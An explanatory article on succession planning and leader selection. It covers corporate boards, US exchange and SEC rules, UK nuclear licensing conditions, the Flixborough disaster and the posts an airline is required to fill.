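# Succession planning and leadership selection in safety-critical organisations and AI developers

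## What does succession planning involve?

Succession planning is how an organisation prepares to replace its leaders. Leaders retire, resign, fall ill and die, and boards dismiss them. Some departures come with a year's notice and others with none, so the preparation has to cover both. In a company, the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can remove them, is responsible for succession planning. In government, statutes and standing orders settle much of it in advance.

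A botched succession costs most businesses money. At a chemical works, a nuclear power station or an airline, it can also lead to deaths, and regulators in some of these industries have written rules about who may hold which post. The AI industry has faced sudden successions too, when OpenAI lost its chief executive in 2023 and the chipmaker Nvidia lost its in 2026.

### The main terms

A *succession plan* is a board's written arrangements for replacing a leader, whether the departure is expected or sudden. O'Reilly's *Model CEO Succession Planning Charter*, a template for boards, splits the plan into an emergency plan and a permanent one. The board reviews both every year, partly without the chief executive present, and approves them in writing.

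The emergency plan names an *emergency successor*, who takes over at once if the leader dies, is incapacitated, resigns or is removed. An *interim chief executive* holds the post while the board looks for a permanent appointee, as finance chief Colette Kress did at Nvidia after Jensen Huang resigned, in the company's words, "effective immediately". One person often fills both roles, but a deputy might also run the company for a weekend until the directors meet and pick somebody else. Stand-ins mostly come from inside the company or its board, according to *Don't Wait to Prepare for an Emergency Succession* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). Anterasian and Ogden, of the search firm Spencer Stuart, add retired chief executives to the list in *Succession planning*.

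Directors may not know what their board's emergency succession plan says, or may not trust it. Directors & Boards' *Taking the Emergency out of CEO Emergency Succession* describes a regional bank where all eleven directors said the board had an emergency plan, but they gave three different names for the successor. At a global bank, the plan clearly named the company's president, but almost all the directors admitted in private that they had no confidence in the arrangement. These two anecdotes from about a decade ago don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that asking each director separately is an easy way to test for it.

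An *order of succession* is a ranked list of the posts whose holders take over, in turn, when the leader is unavailable. US federal agencies must have one, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) requires it to include at least three posts. Where possible, the list for the head of each of the most important departments should include at least one person who works far from the others, so that one disaster is less likely to remove everybody.

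FEMA asks for a list of posts, while the model charter for companies calls for a named individual. A list of posts stays valid when people change jobs, but whoever holds the third post on it may be new or bad at handling a crisis. Naming an individual lets the board assess that person beforehand, but the name is out of date once they leave.

A *delegation of authority* is a written grant that sets out which decisions a deputy may take, and when. It supplements the order of succession, which determines who steps in. FEMA's directive requires an agency to record the powers and any exceptions to them, whether the deputy may pass them on, what brings them into force, how people will be notified, how long they last and what ends them. FEMA prefers to delegate to job titles here too, but accepts that some powers, such as committing funds or classifying information, require particular training or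 certification and may have to go to specific people.

*Key-person risk* is the harm an organisation would suffer from losing one particular individual. Investors worry about the financial harm. CNN's *CFO Colette Kress to serve as interim leader* reported that Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before trading opened on the day of that announcement, though a scandal had been running all week. A company can also lose knowledge that it needs to operate safely, even if nobody resigns. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's guide for British nuclear operators, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), cites the fatal fire and explosion at Esso's Longford plant in Australia, which followed the transfer of key expertise away from the site.

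A *safety-critical post* is a position whose holder can, by act or neglect, cause or prevent serious harm. The Forum's test for nuclear sites is similar, covering any post whose holder's action or inaction could pose an "immediate or latent threat to nuclear safety". An operator who opens the wrong valve may cause an accident within minutes. Latent threats matter a good deal for succession because an engineer who approves a bad design may have moved to another job before it fails.

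### Three levels of leadership

People who talk about "the leader" of a hazardous operation may mean any of three different people.

The chief executive decides budgets, priorities and senior appointments. Bad decisions at this level usually cause harm slowly, through a shrinking maintenance programme or an unfilled vacancy. The holder of a named safety post, such as a nuclear safety manager or the engineer who approves changes to a plant's pipework, is responsible for one defined part of safety and must be qualified for it. The person in command at the scene of an emergency, such as the shift manager of a control room or the captain of an aircraft, has to act on what is known at the time.

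All three can hold safety-critical posts. The Forum's examples for nuclear sites include executive and non-executive directors, the nuclear safety manager and shift managers. Its guide generally leaves out the finance, commercial and procurement departments, unless someone there has specific nuclear safety duties. This is awkward for boards, because a finance director may be a sensible choice to run a company for three months but have no training for its safety decisions.

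Being senior at one level does not give someone authority at another. A chief executive who walks into a control room during a fire is not a competent incident commander just because they outrank everyone there, and an interim chief executive does not acquire their predecessor's safety qualifications. Sometimes the rules forbid delegation. In Britain's defence nuclear programme, the regulator authorises a named post-holder, the "Authorisee", who cannot delegate any part of the role, even informally. If the Authorisee dies, an ordinary deputy cannot automatically take over the role, and presumably the regulator has to authorise someone new. A company can therefore have an excellent plan for replacing its chief executive and still have nobody who can lawfully or safely do one of the other two jobs.

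### The six steps of a leadership change

Any change of leader involves the same six steps, although in a planned retirement the first is trivial and the others may be months apart. In the following invented case, they have to happen quickly. A chemical company has shut its only large plant for maintenance and plans to restart it on Wednesday. Its chief executive, an engineer who personally approves every restart, has a stroke on Sunday night.

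1. Someone establishes that the leader is gone or unfit. Death and resignation are plain enough, but illness can be murky. Two lawyers, Katz and McIntosh, in *A Playbook for Unplanned CEO Transitions*, imagine a chief executive who works from home after a car accident and slowly deteriorates without being fully aware of it. They want the board to settle in advance who makes the judgement: at least its executive committee, with the chief legal officer advising, and the full board if the chief executive objects. They also suggest that the chief executive sign a medical release while healthy, so that the doctor can speak to the directors. In the invented company nobody has any doubts on Sunday. By Tuesday the patient can talk, and he insists that he will approve the restart from his hospital bed. Because he signed a release last year, his neurologist can tell the board that he is unfit, and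 the directors put him on leave.

2. Authority passes to a stand-in. The company's emergency plan names the finance director, and she takes over on Sunday night. Katz and McIntosh would have the board keep several candidates in view, since a criminal indictment and a medical emergency might call for different people. That is reasonable for choosing an interim chief executive over a few days. It is less good for the first night, when three possible successors could mean three people waiting for a phone call. A board can have it both ways by fixing one name for the first days and leaving the interim appointment open.

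3. The limits of the stand-in's authority are known. The finance director's written delegation lets her pay suppliers and sign contracts up to a set value. It excludes restarts, which go to the technical director, who knows the plant. Without that exclusion she might assume that she had inherited all of her predecessor's powers, or the managers might assume that nobody had, and either mistake could be dangerous by Wednesday.

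4. The organisation tells staff, regulators and partners. Katz and McIntosh recommend having a draft press release and stock-exchange filings ready, along with an order in which to make the calls. They expect very few executives to know while the situation is still developing, until the board decides to inform the others. Separately, they want everyone who does know to bear in mind Regulation FD, a US securities rule that forbids a company to disclose such news selectively, for instance to favoured investors, before a public announcement. Their concern is mainly with investors and the law. A plant has a more practical need, which is that the night shift should know whom to ring. The two are compatible: the company can tell its shift managers and the safety regulator on Sunday night that the technical director now approves restarts, and leave out the diagnosis.

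5. The board selects and assesses a permanent leader. After three months the doctors rule out a return. Anterasian and Ogden advise boards to start from where the company needs to be in five to ten years, derive a profile from that, and measure internal candidates against both the profile and comparable outsiders. Their firm sells this kind of work, and their advice is for listed companies in general, so a chemical company would have to add its own questions about process safety. Keeping an up-to-date view of possible outside candidates can take months off an emergency search, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

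6. The stand-in hands authority over, or returns it. Had the chief executive recovered, someone would have had to decide that he was fit, and Katz and McIntosh would give that decision to the same group that judged him unfit. The delegation also needs a definite end, or two people may each believe that they are in charge. Here the finance director's powers lapse on the morning the new chief executive starts. The technical director keeps control of restarts, because the new arrival comes from a consumer-goods company and has never run a reactor.

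### Why safety raises the stakes

A search for a chief executive takes months, but some decisions have to be made within hours. FEMA's model letter of appointment for emergency staff, for example, gives them 12 hours to get essential functions working. An organisation therefore needs someone who can make those decisions in the meantime, and it has to check their competence beforehand.

The second reason is that a stand-in's mistake can outlast their time in the post. The standard example is the chemical plant at Flixborough in England, where one reactor in a row of six developed a crack in the spring of 1974. To avoid a long shutdown, staff removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without making engineering drawings or calculations. The acting chief mechanical engineer who signed off the work did not have the qualifications or experience for the post, according to IChemE,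 the professional body for chemical engineers. Nobody pressure-tested the installed pipework, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* by HSE, Britain's safety regulator.

About two months later, during a start-up, a cloud of vapour escaped and exploded. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that 28 people died: all 18 in the control room and ten other operators. The court of inquiry accepted the failure of the temporary pipe as the most likely immediate cause.

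The inquiry also found that the post of works engineer was vacant. The company's senior staff were chemical engineers, and Chemical Industry Journal's *Flixborough 50 Years on* quotes the inquiry's finding that none of them could recognise a simple engineering problem. This was a succession failure at the middle level. The senior managers were qualified, but in the wrong discipline. The error was in the pipework before the control room crew began starting up the plant.

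The empty post was only part of the cause of the disaster. *U.K. INQUIRY FINDING*, a newspaper report of May 1975, says the court blamed "a coincidence of a number of unlikely errors" and spread responsibility across many people, at board level and below. A single accident also cannot show how often vacancies lead to harm, since plants that manage without an accident under an acting engineer do not get an inquiry. Flixborough does show how a vacancy can lead to harm, and that the post need not be near the top.

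A partial remedy is to let a stand-in halt work but reserve restarts and modifications for someone with the right qualifications. Stopping a process is usually less dangerous than starting or altering one, although some shutdowns carry hazards of their own. But waiting for the qualified person costs money every day, and Flixborough's staff put in the pipe to avoid a long shutdown.

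## How do listed companies choose and replace a chief executive?

A listed company is one whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Its shareholders elect the board of directors. In the United States, the main rule on chief executive succession is one of the conditions the exchange sets for staying listed. The rule applies to chemical companies and clothes shops alike, and it leaves the choice of leader to the board.

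### What the exchanges require

Section 303A.09 of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) manual requires listed companies to adopt corporate governance guidelines, which describe how the board works, and post them on their websites. The guidelines must address seven subjects, including directors' qualifications, directors' pay and management succession. The manual's commentary on succession (NYSE, 2016) calls for policies on choosing a chief executive, reviewing their performance, and handling succession "in the event of an emergency or the retirement of the CEO". Management succession is still on the list in *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a chart of the current rules by the law firm Weil.

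The board decides nearly everything else. The rule does not require the board to name an emergency successor, consider outsiders, test candidates in any particular way or fill a vacancy by a deadline. It also sets no qualifications for a chief executive.

The requirement dates from the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, asked the exchanges to review their standards, and an NYSE committee proposed the guidelines in June 2002. The law professor Jennifer O'Hare (2022) notes in *Corporate Governance Guidelines* that several of the experts who commented wanted a stricter approach called "comply or explain", in which a company either follows a recommended practice or tells its shareholders why it doesn't. The London Stock Exchange chose this approach after the same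 scandals, and the UK Corporate Governance Code uses it. The NYSE committee gave no reason for not adopting it. O'Hare suggests that the committee may have feared losing companies to the NYSE's competitor Nasdaq, but she accepts that nobody can be certain.

If the NYSE recommended that every board name an emergency successor, on a comply-or-explain basis, a board without one would have to say so. Under the present rule, that board can say it is committed to succession planning without mentioning that it has no emergency successor.

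Nasdaq has no equivalent rule, and Weil's chart lists governance guidelines there as "Not addressed". Nasdaq does require independent directors to select or recommend candidates for the board, but that requirement does not cover the board's choice of chief executive. Some Nasdaq companies publish guidelines anyway, including Amazon and Apple, which were among the fifty large companies whose guidelines O'Hare read.

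A controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, must publish the guidelines if it is listed on the NYSE. However, NYSE (2026) exempts it from having a majority of independent directors, an independent compensation committee, or an independent *nominating committee*, the board committee that proposes directors and often runs the search for a chief executive. A founder with 51% of the votes could therefore fill most of the board with employees and relatives, who would then write the policy for replacing the founder. The directors who aren't managers must still meet regularly without the managers, which gives them a chance to discuss replacing the founder. Foreign companies may follow the practice of their home country instead.

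Enforcement relies heavily on the chief executive, who must certify every year that they know of no violation and promptly tell the exchange about any that an executive discovers. The NYSE can issue a public reprimand letter, and it can suspend or delist a company that breaks the rules repeatedly or flagrantly. It acknowledges in its commentary that delisting can hurt the shareholders the rules protect, so it uses that penalty sparingly. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change as Modified by Amendment No. 1* (2009) also mentions a milder penalty for disclosure failures, a "below compliance" marker on the company's ticker symbol. These penalties can apply to a company that publishes nothing about succession, but a single vague sentence is presumably enough to comply.

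### What companies publish

O'Hare's sample was the fifty largest public companies in the United States in 2020. All of them addressed management succession in their guidelines, but they mostly disclosed only who was responsible for the planning and kept the policies private. The whole board was responsible at more than half of the companies, either alone or with a committee's help. At the others, a committee was responsible, most often the compensation committee, which sets executives' pay. Most companies committed in their guidelines to discussing succession once a year.

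Walmart's guidelines of February 2020, which are fairly typical, listed "requiring, approving and overseeing the implementation of the Company's succession plans" among the board's duties. Shareholders could learn from this who was responsible for the plans, but not what the plans contained.

Procter & Gamble's guidelines of June 2019 were more specific. They required the directors who weren't employees to meet at least once a year to "review the performance and succession plan for the Company's Chief Executive Officer", and to review continuity plans for the other principal officers. Excluding employees is sensible, because directors may hold back if the person they are planning to replace is present. O'Hare found that very few companies dealt with this problem. Johnson & Johnson and JPMorgan Chase did so by having the lead independent director guide the discussion. Berkshire Hathaway's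 guidelines provided for the independent directors to review succession regularly.

Anterasian and Ogden note that boards have to weigh disclosure against the need to protect sensitive information about candidates. If a company announces its favourite, the other contenders know they have lost and may take jobs elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep names secret, but a board could still publish its timetable, the kind of assessment it uses and whether it has an emergency successor.

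Most of the published guidelines in O'Hare's study left it unclear whether the board had to follow them, and none required the company to report when the board didn't. If the directors skip the annual discussion, shareholders may never find out.

### What shareholders can demand

Shareholders who want a stricter policy can propose one at the annual meeting. SEC Rule 14a-8 allows those who own enough stock to put a proposal in the papers the company sends out before the vote. The company may leave out a proposal about its "ordinary business", and until 2009 the SEC's staff treated succession as ordinary business. They relied partly on a 1998 SEC release that gave the hiring, promotion and termination of employees as examples.

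In late September 2009 the union LIUNA tested that position at the grocery chain Whole Foods. According to *Examining the Impact of SEC Guidance Changes on CEO Succession*, the union wanted the company to adopt and disclose a detailed written policy with these features, among others:

- The board reviews the succession plan every year.
- It develops criteria for the chief executive's post that reflect the business strategy, and evaluates candidates through a formal assessment.
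- It identifies and develops internal candidates.
- It starts planning at least three years before an expected change, and keeps an emergency plan as well.

This goes well beyond the NYSE's rule. The three-year minimum is the most demanding part, because the board can meet it only if it knows roughly when the chief executive means to leave, so somebody has to raise the subject while things are going well. Three years is also long enough to move a promising manager into a bigger job and see how they do. The minimum doesn't help if the chief executive resigns at a week's notice, which is presumably why the union also asked for the emergency plan.

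A month later the SEC's staff changed their position. In their bulletin, included in the SEC's *Shareholder Proposals*, they reasoned that succession planning is one of a board's key functions because a vacancy can harm the company. Companies could generally no longer exclude proposals about succession planning. According to *Corp Fin Issues Staff Legal Bulletin on “Risk” and “CEO Succession Planning” Shareholder Proposals* (2009), however, a company could still exclude a proposal that tried to micro-manage it. A company could therefore probably exclude a proposal requiring it to appoint a particular person, but probably not one requiring it to keep an emergency plan.

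Shareholders can rely on the 2009 position much less today. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped telling companies whether their reasons for most exclusions were good enough, and in August 2026 they stopped altogether (Deloitte, *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8*, 2026). A company that wants to leave out a proposal must still file its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*).

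The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has encouraged companies to decide for themselves. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Withdraws Indefinitely from the Shareholder Proposal Process* quotes him telling them that "what was once extraordinary" may now count as ordinary. He was not discussing succession specifically, but a company could use the same argument to treat choosing a chief executive as a hiring matter again.

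A shareholder who disagrees with a company's decision to exclude a proposal can sue. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* reports six such lawsuits in the 2025–2026 season, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous fifty years. Five of the six concerned the ordinary-business exclusion. Ballotpedia reported that the SEC was due to publish a proposal in October 2026 to rescind Rule 14a-8. Rescission would leave these disputes to the states where companies are incorporated.

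### How a board makes the choice

The rules do not prescribe a method, so boards mostly take one from advisers. Anterasian and Ogden set out a full process in a chapter of the NYSE's guide for listed companies. They base it on their search firm's experience with clients and cite no figures on how often it produces a good chief executive, so the chapter is best read as a description of what careful boards do.

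The invented chemical company from the previous section can illustrate the process, starting when the board knows that its chief executive will not return after his stroke.

The directors first agree on a strategy, because someone who is good at rescuing a failing business may be bad at running a steady one. They then write a role specification, which lists what the new chief executive will have to do and the skills each task needs. If the company wants to move from bulk solvents into household paints over the next ten years, for example, the tasks might include winning shelf space from retailers and cutting costs at the old plant. The directors also discuss whether they want somebody who fits the company's culture or somebody who will change it.

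Anterasian and Ogden warn boards against choosing a person who mimics the incumbent's strengths. This is good advice for a company that is changing direction, but at a hazardous plant it can mean losing important technical knowledge. If the old chief executive understood the reactors and the board looks for a retail expert, someone else must have that knowledge. The specification should name that person's post (here the technical director's) and the decisions that go with it.

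**Internal candidates.** The two plausible insiders are the technical director and the head of sales. Neither has run a company, and boards tend to judge people like them by how well they do their present jobs. The directors should instead look for evidence of how each would handle the tasks in the specification. If the paints business doubled its sales under the head of sales, they need to find out how much of the growth came from that person's work and how much from a rising market. They talk to people who have worked with each candidate. They also consider business judgement and self-awareness, because the company's problems will have changed within six months of the appointment.

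The assessment will turn up gaps, such as a technical director who has never dealt with retailers or investors. In a planned succession, the board could offer that candidate a two-year assignment in the paints business and regular presentations to the board, then reassess. If the chief executive has a stroke, the board has no time for this. Anterasian and Ogden therefore recommend starting early in a chief executive's tenure, though this may feel odd when the person has just arrived. Starting early also makes the subject routine, so raising it later doesn't look like a hint to leave.

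**Outside benchmarking.** At the same time, the board compares its insiders with executives elsewhere, through desk research, introductions or a formal search. This is meant to correct a company's inflated view of its own people, which Anterasian and Ogden have seen even at firms known for producing good managers. A board can also underrate its insiders, because it has watched them fail but may know an outsider mainly by reputation. References from people who saw the outsider's failures help make the comparison fairer.

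A small committee does the detailed work and recommends a candidate. Anterasian and Ogden suggest three or four directors, often including the lead director or a non-executive chair. They prefer to include two former chief executives, but not serving ones, who are too busy. They would usually leave out the audit committee chair for the same reason. A chemical company might reserve one of the places for a director who has run a plant, because two retired chief executives from retail and banking may not know what to ask a candidate about process safety.

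The serving chief executive normally advises the group and makes sure that the directors get to know the senior managers. That role shrinks as the decision approaches. In the invented case, the chief executive has fallen ill, so the board loses the help of the person who knows the internal candidates best.

**The board's vote.** The committee reports to the full board when the process begins, after it drafts the criteria, after it assesses internal candidates and after it compares them with external ones. The other directors can object at each of these points, before the committee recommends anyone. The full board still makes the appointment, and a director who first hears the candidate's name on the day of the vote has grounds to ask for a delay.

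**The yearly review.** Succession planning resumes once the new chief executive has settled in. Anterasian and Ogden advise a thorough review of the company's senior people at least once a year, and they report that many boards track succession for the top 10 or 12 posts. This cut-off is wrong for a hazardous business because it can miss safety-critical posts. The vacant post of works engineer at Flixborough, for example, might well have ranked below the top dozen. A board can fix this by adding every safety-critical post to the list, however junior its holder.

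### The emergency plan

For the separate emergency plan, Anterasian and Ogden want the chair of the board, or of the responsible committee, to know who is willing to step in as well as who is able. A retired chief executive, for example, may seem ideal but not want to come back.

The emergency successor need not be a candidate for the permanent job. A 70-year-old who knows the company may be the best person to run it for three months but a poor choice for ten years. If the stand-in wants the permanent job and is a director, they should stay off the committee that runs the search. The board should settle this before an emergency, when nobody has reason to take it personally.

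Anterasian and Ogden also recommend a plan for what they call accelerated succession, for when the board begins to doubt the chief executive's performance or its relationship with them. This is harder to prepare than a plan for sudden death, because the chief executive helps to write the emergency procedures and would probably not enjoy drafting this one. The independent directors therefore have to prepare it in the meetings they hold without management.

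In surveys on succession planning, "board succession" usually means replacing directors, not the chief executive. Nasdaq's *3rd Annual Global Governance Pulse* (2026), produced by the exchange's own governance business, reports that 43% of respondents had a formal board succession plan. Another 43% analysed the skills they needed when a seat opened, and 11% had no plan, down from 15% a year earlier. Financial services supplied 30% of the respondents, so the figures may not hold for industrial companies. A company with a board succession plan may also still have nobody ready to become chief executive.

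The results of even a survey about chief executives would depend on its questions. Directors can all say they have an emergency plan and still disagree about whom it names, as they did at the regional bank.

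## How do regulators control who runs a nuclear site, an airline or a bank?

Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and banking go further than the stock exchanges, which leave the choice of a chief executive to the board and set no qualifications for the job. Britain's nuclear regulator makes each site operator show that it has enough competent people, then inspects the evidence. US aviation law lists the management posts an airline must fill and the certificates and experience most of the holders need. Britain's bank regulators vet each senior manager before they start work.

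### Nuclear sites in Britain

A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a civil nuclear site in Britain. Two of the licence's conditions largely determine who may do what. Licence Condition 36 concerns the organisation as a whole, and Licence Condition 12 concerns individuals.

Condition 36, which ONR's *LC 36* reproduces in full, requires the company to provide enough money and staff to operate the site safely. The company must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classifying each change by its importance for safety and justifying it in writing. ONR can require the company to submit parts of this system for approval, and the company then needs ONR's approval to change those parts.

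Under Condition 12, only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" may do work that could affect the safety of operations. The company must appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise the operations that matter most. ONR's *Licence Condition 12*, a guide for inspectors, gives an example definition that requires a duly authorised person to have demonstrated knowledge of the plant and its safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe to operate.

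Neither condition lists the posts a company must have. Most licence conditions set a goal and leave the operator to work out how to meet it. The company therefore has to explain which posts matter for safety, and the inspector has to judge whether the explanation is sound.

### Which nuclear posts count

The company gives its explanation in a *nuclear baseline*, its documented case that its structure, staffing and skills are enough for safety. The baseline can be a document, a database or a mixture. It identifies the work that affects nuclear safety, the posts responsible for that work, and the number of people and competence needed. The company then compares these requirements with its current staff.

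Rank should not decide who is included in a company's nuclear baseline. In *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), the regulator ONR asks companies to work down through the organisation until they reach work that has no effect on nuclear safety. Control room staff, maintenance workers and people who write safety cases can all belong in the baseline, even if they manage nobody. So can people at corporate headquarters and contractors who work as if they were the company's own staff.

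The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum warns against defining support for nuclear safety too broadly. A company would have less time to examine changes to the control room if it examined every change to the canteen as closely, on the grounds that operators have to eat. The Forum also rejects a baseline made up only of senior managers.

The Forum wants the baseline to describe a "fully capable organisation", with enough people for normal operations and foreseeable emergencies. This is more than the minimum crew needed to shut the plant down and keep it safe, which might be enough for one night but could not run the site for a year.

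The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) asks companies to check two things when they combine several roles in one post. The roles must not conflict, so the same person should not run an activity and oversee it, and the person must have time for all of them. Both checks are useful when somebody leaves, because the easiest way to cover an empty post is to give its duties to a colleague. The organisation chart may then show every duty covered even though the colleague has no time for the extra work.

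ONR states that the competence requirement in Condition 12 extends to directors and the board. The Forum gives the human resources director as one example of a director who may belong in the baseline. A director responsible for having enough trained staff can affect nuclear safety indirectly.

### How somebody qualifies for a nuclear post

In the UK, the company, not the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decides whether a person is competent. The company writes a profile of the role, sets the competence requirements, provides the training and assesses the candidate. In the United States, the nuclear regulator licenses reactor operators, who must pass examinations.

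ONR expects a duly authorised person to pass a challenging assessment by competent assessors before appointment. The company should then issue a letter of appointment, or an equivalent, that is in date and records any limits on what the person may do. The company should also reassess and reauthorise the person periodically.

When a candidate falls short on one or two points, the company can restrict their duties or supervise them until they meet the full requirements. It can also waive part of the training for experienced candidates, but ONR wants few waivers and expects these candidates to be assessed to the same or an equivalent standard. A new arrival who ran a similar plant for 20 years might therefore skip a course on pumps, but would still have to answer questions about them.

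Inspectors check a sample of the paperwork. ONR suggests that they then walk round the plant with the people in these posts, ask them to explain their jobs and compare their answers with the written profiles. This is sensible because a company can have complete training records even if its staff have forgotten the training. The check still covers only a sample, and it is a better test of whether people understand their work than of how they would behave in an emergency.

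If ONR considers a duly authorised person already in post unfit and notifies the company, the company must stop that person from acting in the role. As worded, this power covers only duly authorised persons, so ONR cannot use it to remove a chief executive who holds no such authorisation.

### When a nuclear post falls vacant

The rules for an empty post depend mostly on how long it will stay empty and on whether anybody else's duties change.

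The company should include enough spare people in the baseline to cover short absences, such as holidays, training or a week of flu. It works out how many it needs using a "utilisation factor", the proportion of working time for which it assumes a person is available. If the factor is 80%, a job that always needs four people present requires a staff of five.

If an absence lasts more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal risk assessment of its effect on the person's safety duties. The Forum suggests asking how long the arrangement will last, whether it affects only routine work and how critical the post is. The answers may differ a lot between two engineers of the same grade, since one may write reports that can wait and the other may be the only person who can approve a repair.

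When a company brings in somebody to cover a long absence or a vacancy, ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) calls for the temporary change to have a defined duration, reviews where appropriate and an exit strategy. At the end, the company either returns to the old arrangement or makes the new one permanent. These conditions address the problem that people often get used to acting appointments. For example, a company might appoint an acting head of maintenance for three months, find that nothing has gone wrong and stop looking for a qualified one.

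ONR's inspectors watch for prolonged appointments of people who are not fully qualified, which may be a sign that the company is short of money or reluctant to spend it on safety. ONR tells inspectors to look for an innocent explanation, such as a national shortage of the relevant skill, before they take the matter further.

A company can handle a permanent replacement under Condition 12, without a full assessment of organisational change, if the newcomer meets the same competence requirements and the duties stay the same. ONR makes an exception when a contractor replaces an employee, because the company may be losing knowledge it should keep in-house. It also makes exceptions when several people in one area change at once, or when the appointment shifts duties between posts.

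These rules directly address the failure at Flixborough. A nuclear company with no works engineer should find the gap when it compares its staff with its baseline. It should then assess the risk, and it should not let an acting engineer approve pipework without evidence that he is competent. However, if the company had not recognised beforehand that the works engineer matters for safety, and so left the post out of its baseline, the post could stay empty without triggering any of these checks.

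### Single points of failure

A company can have no vacancies and still depend on one person, whom the industry calls a *singleton*. ONR expects companies to search their baselines for singletons, people with too many or conflicting roles, and groups of staff who will retire at about the same time. It also expects them to have a succession plan for any weakness they find and, where appropriate, a contingency plan.

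The Forum's guide gives an example of such a search. The principal engineer has a trained and available successor, so no further action is needed. The safety case author's successor is still in training, so the company must keep the post under review. The safety manager is about to retire and the company has done nothing, so it needs to act immediately.

The example distinguishes a successor who is ready from one who has only been named. A listed company's emergency plan may consist of a name and a telephone number, and the board can then mark the item complete. Under the Forum's scheme, the item stays open until the successor can do the job. That could take years for some nuclear specialists, and the Forum warns against underestimating how long it takes to gain the relevant experience.

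Suppose a fuel plant has one criticality specialist, who makes sure that nuclear material cannot start an accidental chain reaction. She falls ill and will be away for three months. The company finds that her deputy can check routine movements of material but has never assessed a new process. It limits the deputy to routine checks, postpones a planned new process and borrows a specialist from another site for anything urgent. It also sets a date to review the arrangement in case she is away for longer.

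ONR lists postponing work as one way to deal with a shortage of people, alongside recruitment, redeployment and contractors, though it can be expensive. Its inspectors are supposed to ask whether the board and executives would be willing to delay a programme if they lacked the people for it and had no suitable contingency. Inspectors may learn more about a succession plan from the answer than from the plan itself, because a company that will never postpone anything has to accept whichever stand-in is available.

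Companies can depend less on singletons by training a second person or making jobs more interchangeable. Where skills are scarce, some may employ more specialists than they currently need. Some companies also interview long-serving staff before they leave, to record what they know. The Forum concedes that short notice periods may leave too little time for this, so it would be safer to start before anybody resigns.

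The Forum's definition of "singleton" leaves a gap because it covers technical competence but not managerial competence. An irreplaceable chief executive is therefore not a singleton unless the company also relies on their technical knowledge. The company may still identify the risk in other ways, for instance by noticing that the chief executive is 66. But a search for singletons and upcoming retirements could miss a founder of 40 who has no plans to leave.

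### Changing the people at the top

ONR applies the controls on organisational change to the board and executive team because it considers that a change in their composition or knowledge can significantly affect nuclear safety, even if control room staffing stays the same.

Suppose the chief executive of a nuclear company resigns. If a deputy who already meets the competence requirements for the post takes over the same duties, the company can probably treat this as a like-for-like replacement. If the finance director covers the post while keeping her own, one person now has the duties of two posts, so the company should assess the change. It might then give decisions about nuclear safety to the operations director.

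Bigger changes receive more scrutiny. British nuclear companies usually sort them into four categories:

- Category 1 covers changes such as a wholesale reorganisation, or anything that might undermine the basis on which ONR granted the licence. The company needs ONR's formal agreement before it goes ahead.
- Category 2 covers changes with a significant potential effect. The company notifies ONR in writing at least 20 working days beforehand, and ONR can decide to review the proposal, in which case the company must wait for its agreement.
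- Categories 3 and 4 cover lesser changes. The company records them in a register that inspectors can sample, and ONR can ask to review any of them.

The company has to choose the category based on what could happen if it planned or carried out the change badly, ignoring the safeguards it intends to use. A competent person independent of the change should check the choice. Otherwise a manager in a hurry could overstate the safeguards and put a dangerous reorganisation in Category 4.

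ONR also warns against "salami slicing", where a company divides a large change into small ones that look harmless. A new chief executive could do this without meaning to, by replacing the operations director in March, merging two engineering teams in April and moving the safety department to headquarters in May. Each step might look minor, but by June few senior people would know how the site used to work. The Forum recommends periodic reviews of all the changes together, and some companies send their nuclear safety committee a quarterly summary of them.

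The system suits planned changes better than sudden ones. A chief executive's sudden death, for example, leaves no time for the twenty-working-day period. The Forum's guide generally requires approval before a change takes effect, but according to a footnote this may be impossible when somebody leaves after a short notice period. A company that has already trained a successor may be able to make a like-for-like replacement and avoid most of the process. The rules therefore reward succession planning, although neither licence condition uses the term.

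ONR's inspectors are to ask the board or executives, managers and the workforce whether "appropriate succession planning is in place", which is one of the items in their guide. They can then check whether the answers from each group agree.

### What ONR can do about a bad change

ONR's strongest power under Condition 36 is to halt a change to the company's structure or resources. The company cannot restart the change without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely and to settle most disagreements by discussion.

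ONR calls its power to require agreement to a Category 1 change a "derived" power. The company writes the requirement into its own procedures with ONR's consent, and the requirement has no formal legal basis of its own. A company would gain little by ignoring it, because ONR has the power to halt a change. The arrangement also lets both sides avoid a formal legal order for every large reorganisation.

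None of these powers is much use against a resignation. Although ONR can stop a company from abolishing its engineering department, it can't keep the chief engineer from leaving, so it has to concentrate on whether the company prepared for the loss.

### Airlines in the United States

US aviation law is more specific. Section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations requires an airline that operates under Part 121, the rules for most scheduled services with larger aircraft, to have qualified people serving full-time in five posts:

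- director of safety
- director of operations
- chief pilot
- director of maintenance
- chief inspector, who is responsible for the inspection of maintenance work

Section 119.69 sets a shorter list for many smaller commuter and charter operators that omits the director of safety and the chief inspector. Neither list includes the chief executive.

The regulations also set specific qualifications for most of these people. Under section 119.67, a large airline's director of operations must hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the highest grade of US pilot certificate, and have experience as a captain and a manager of flight operations. The chief pilot needs the same certificate, with a rating for at least one of the aircraft the airline flies. The director of maintenance and the chief inspector need mechanics' certificates. The director of safety must meet only a general requirement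 for suitable training, experience and expertise.

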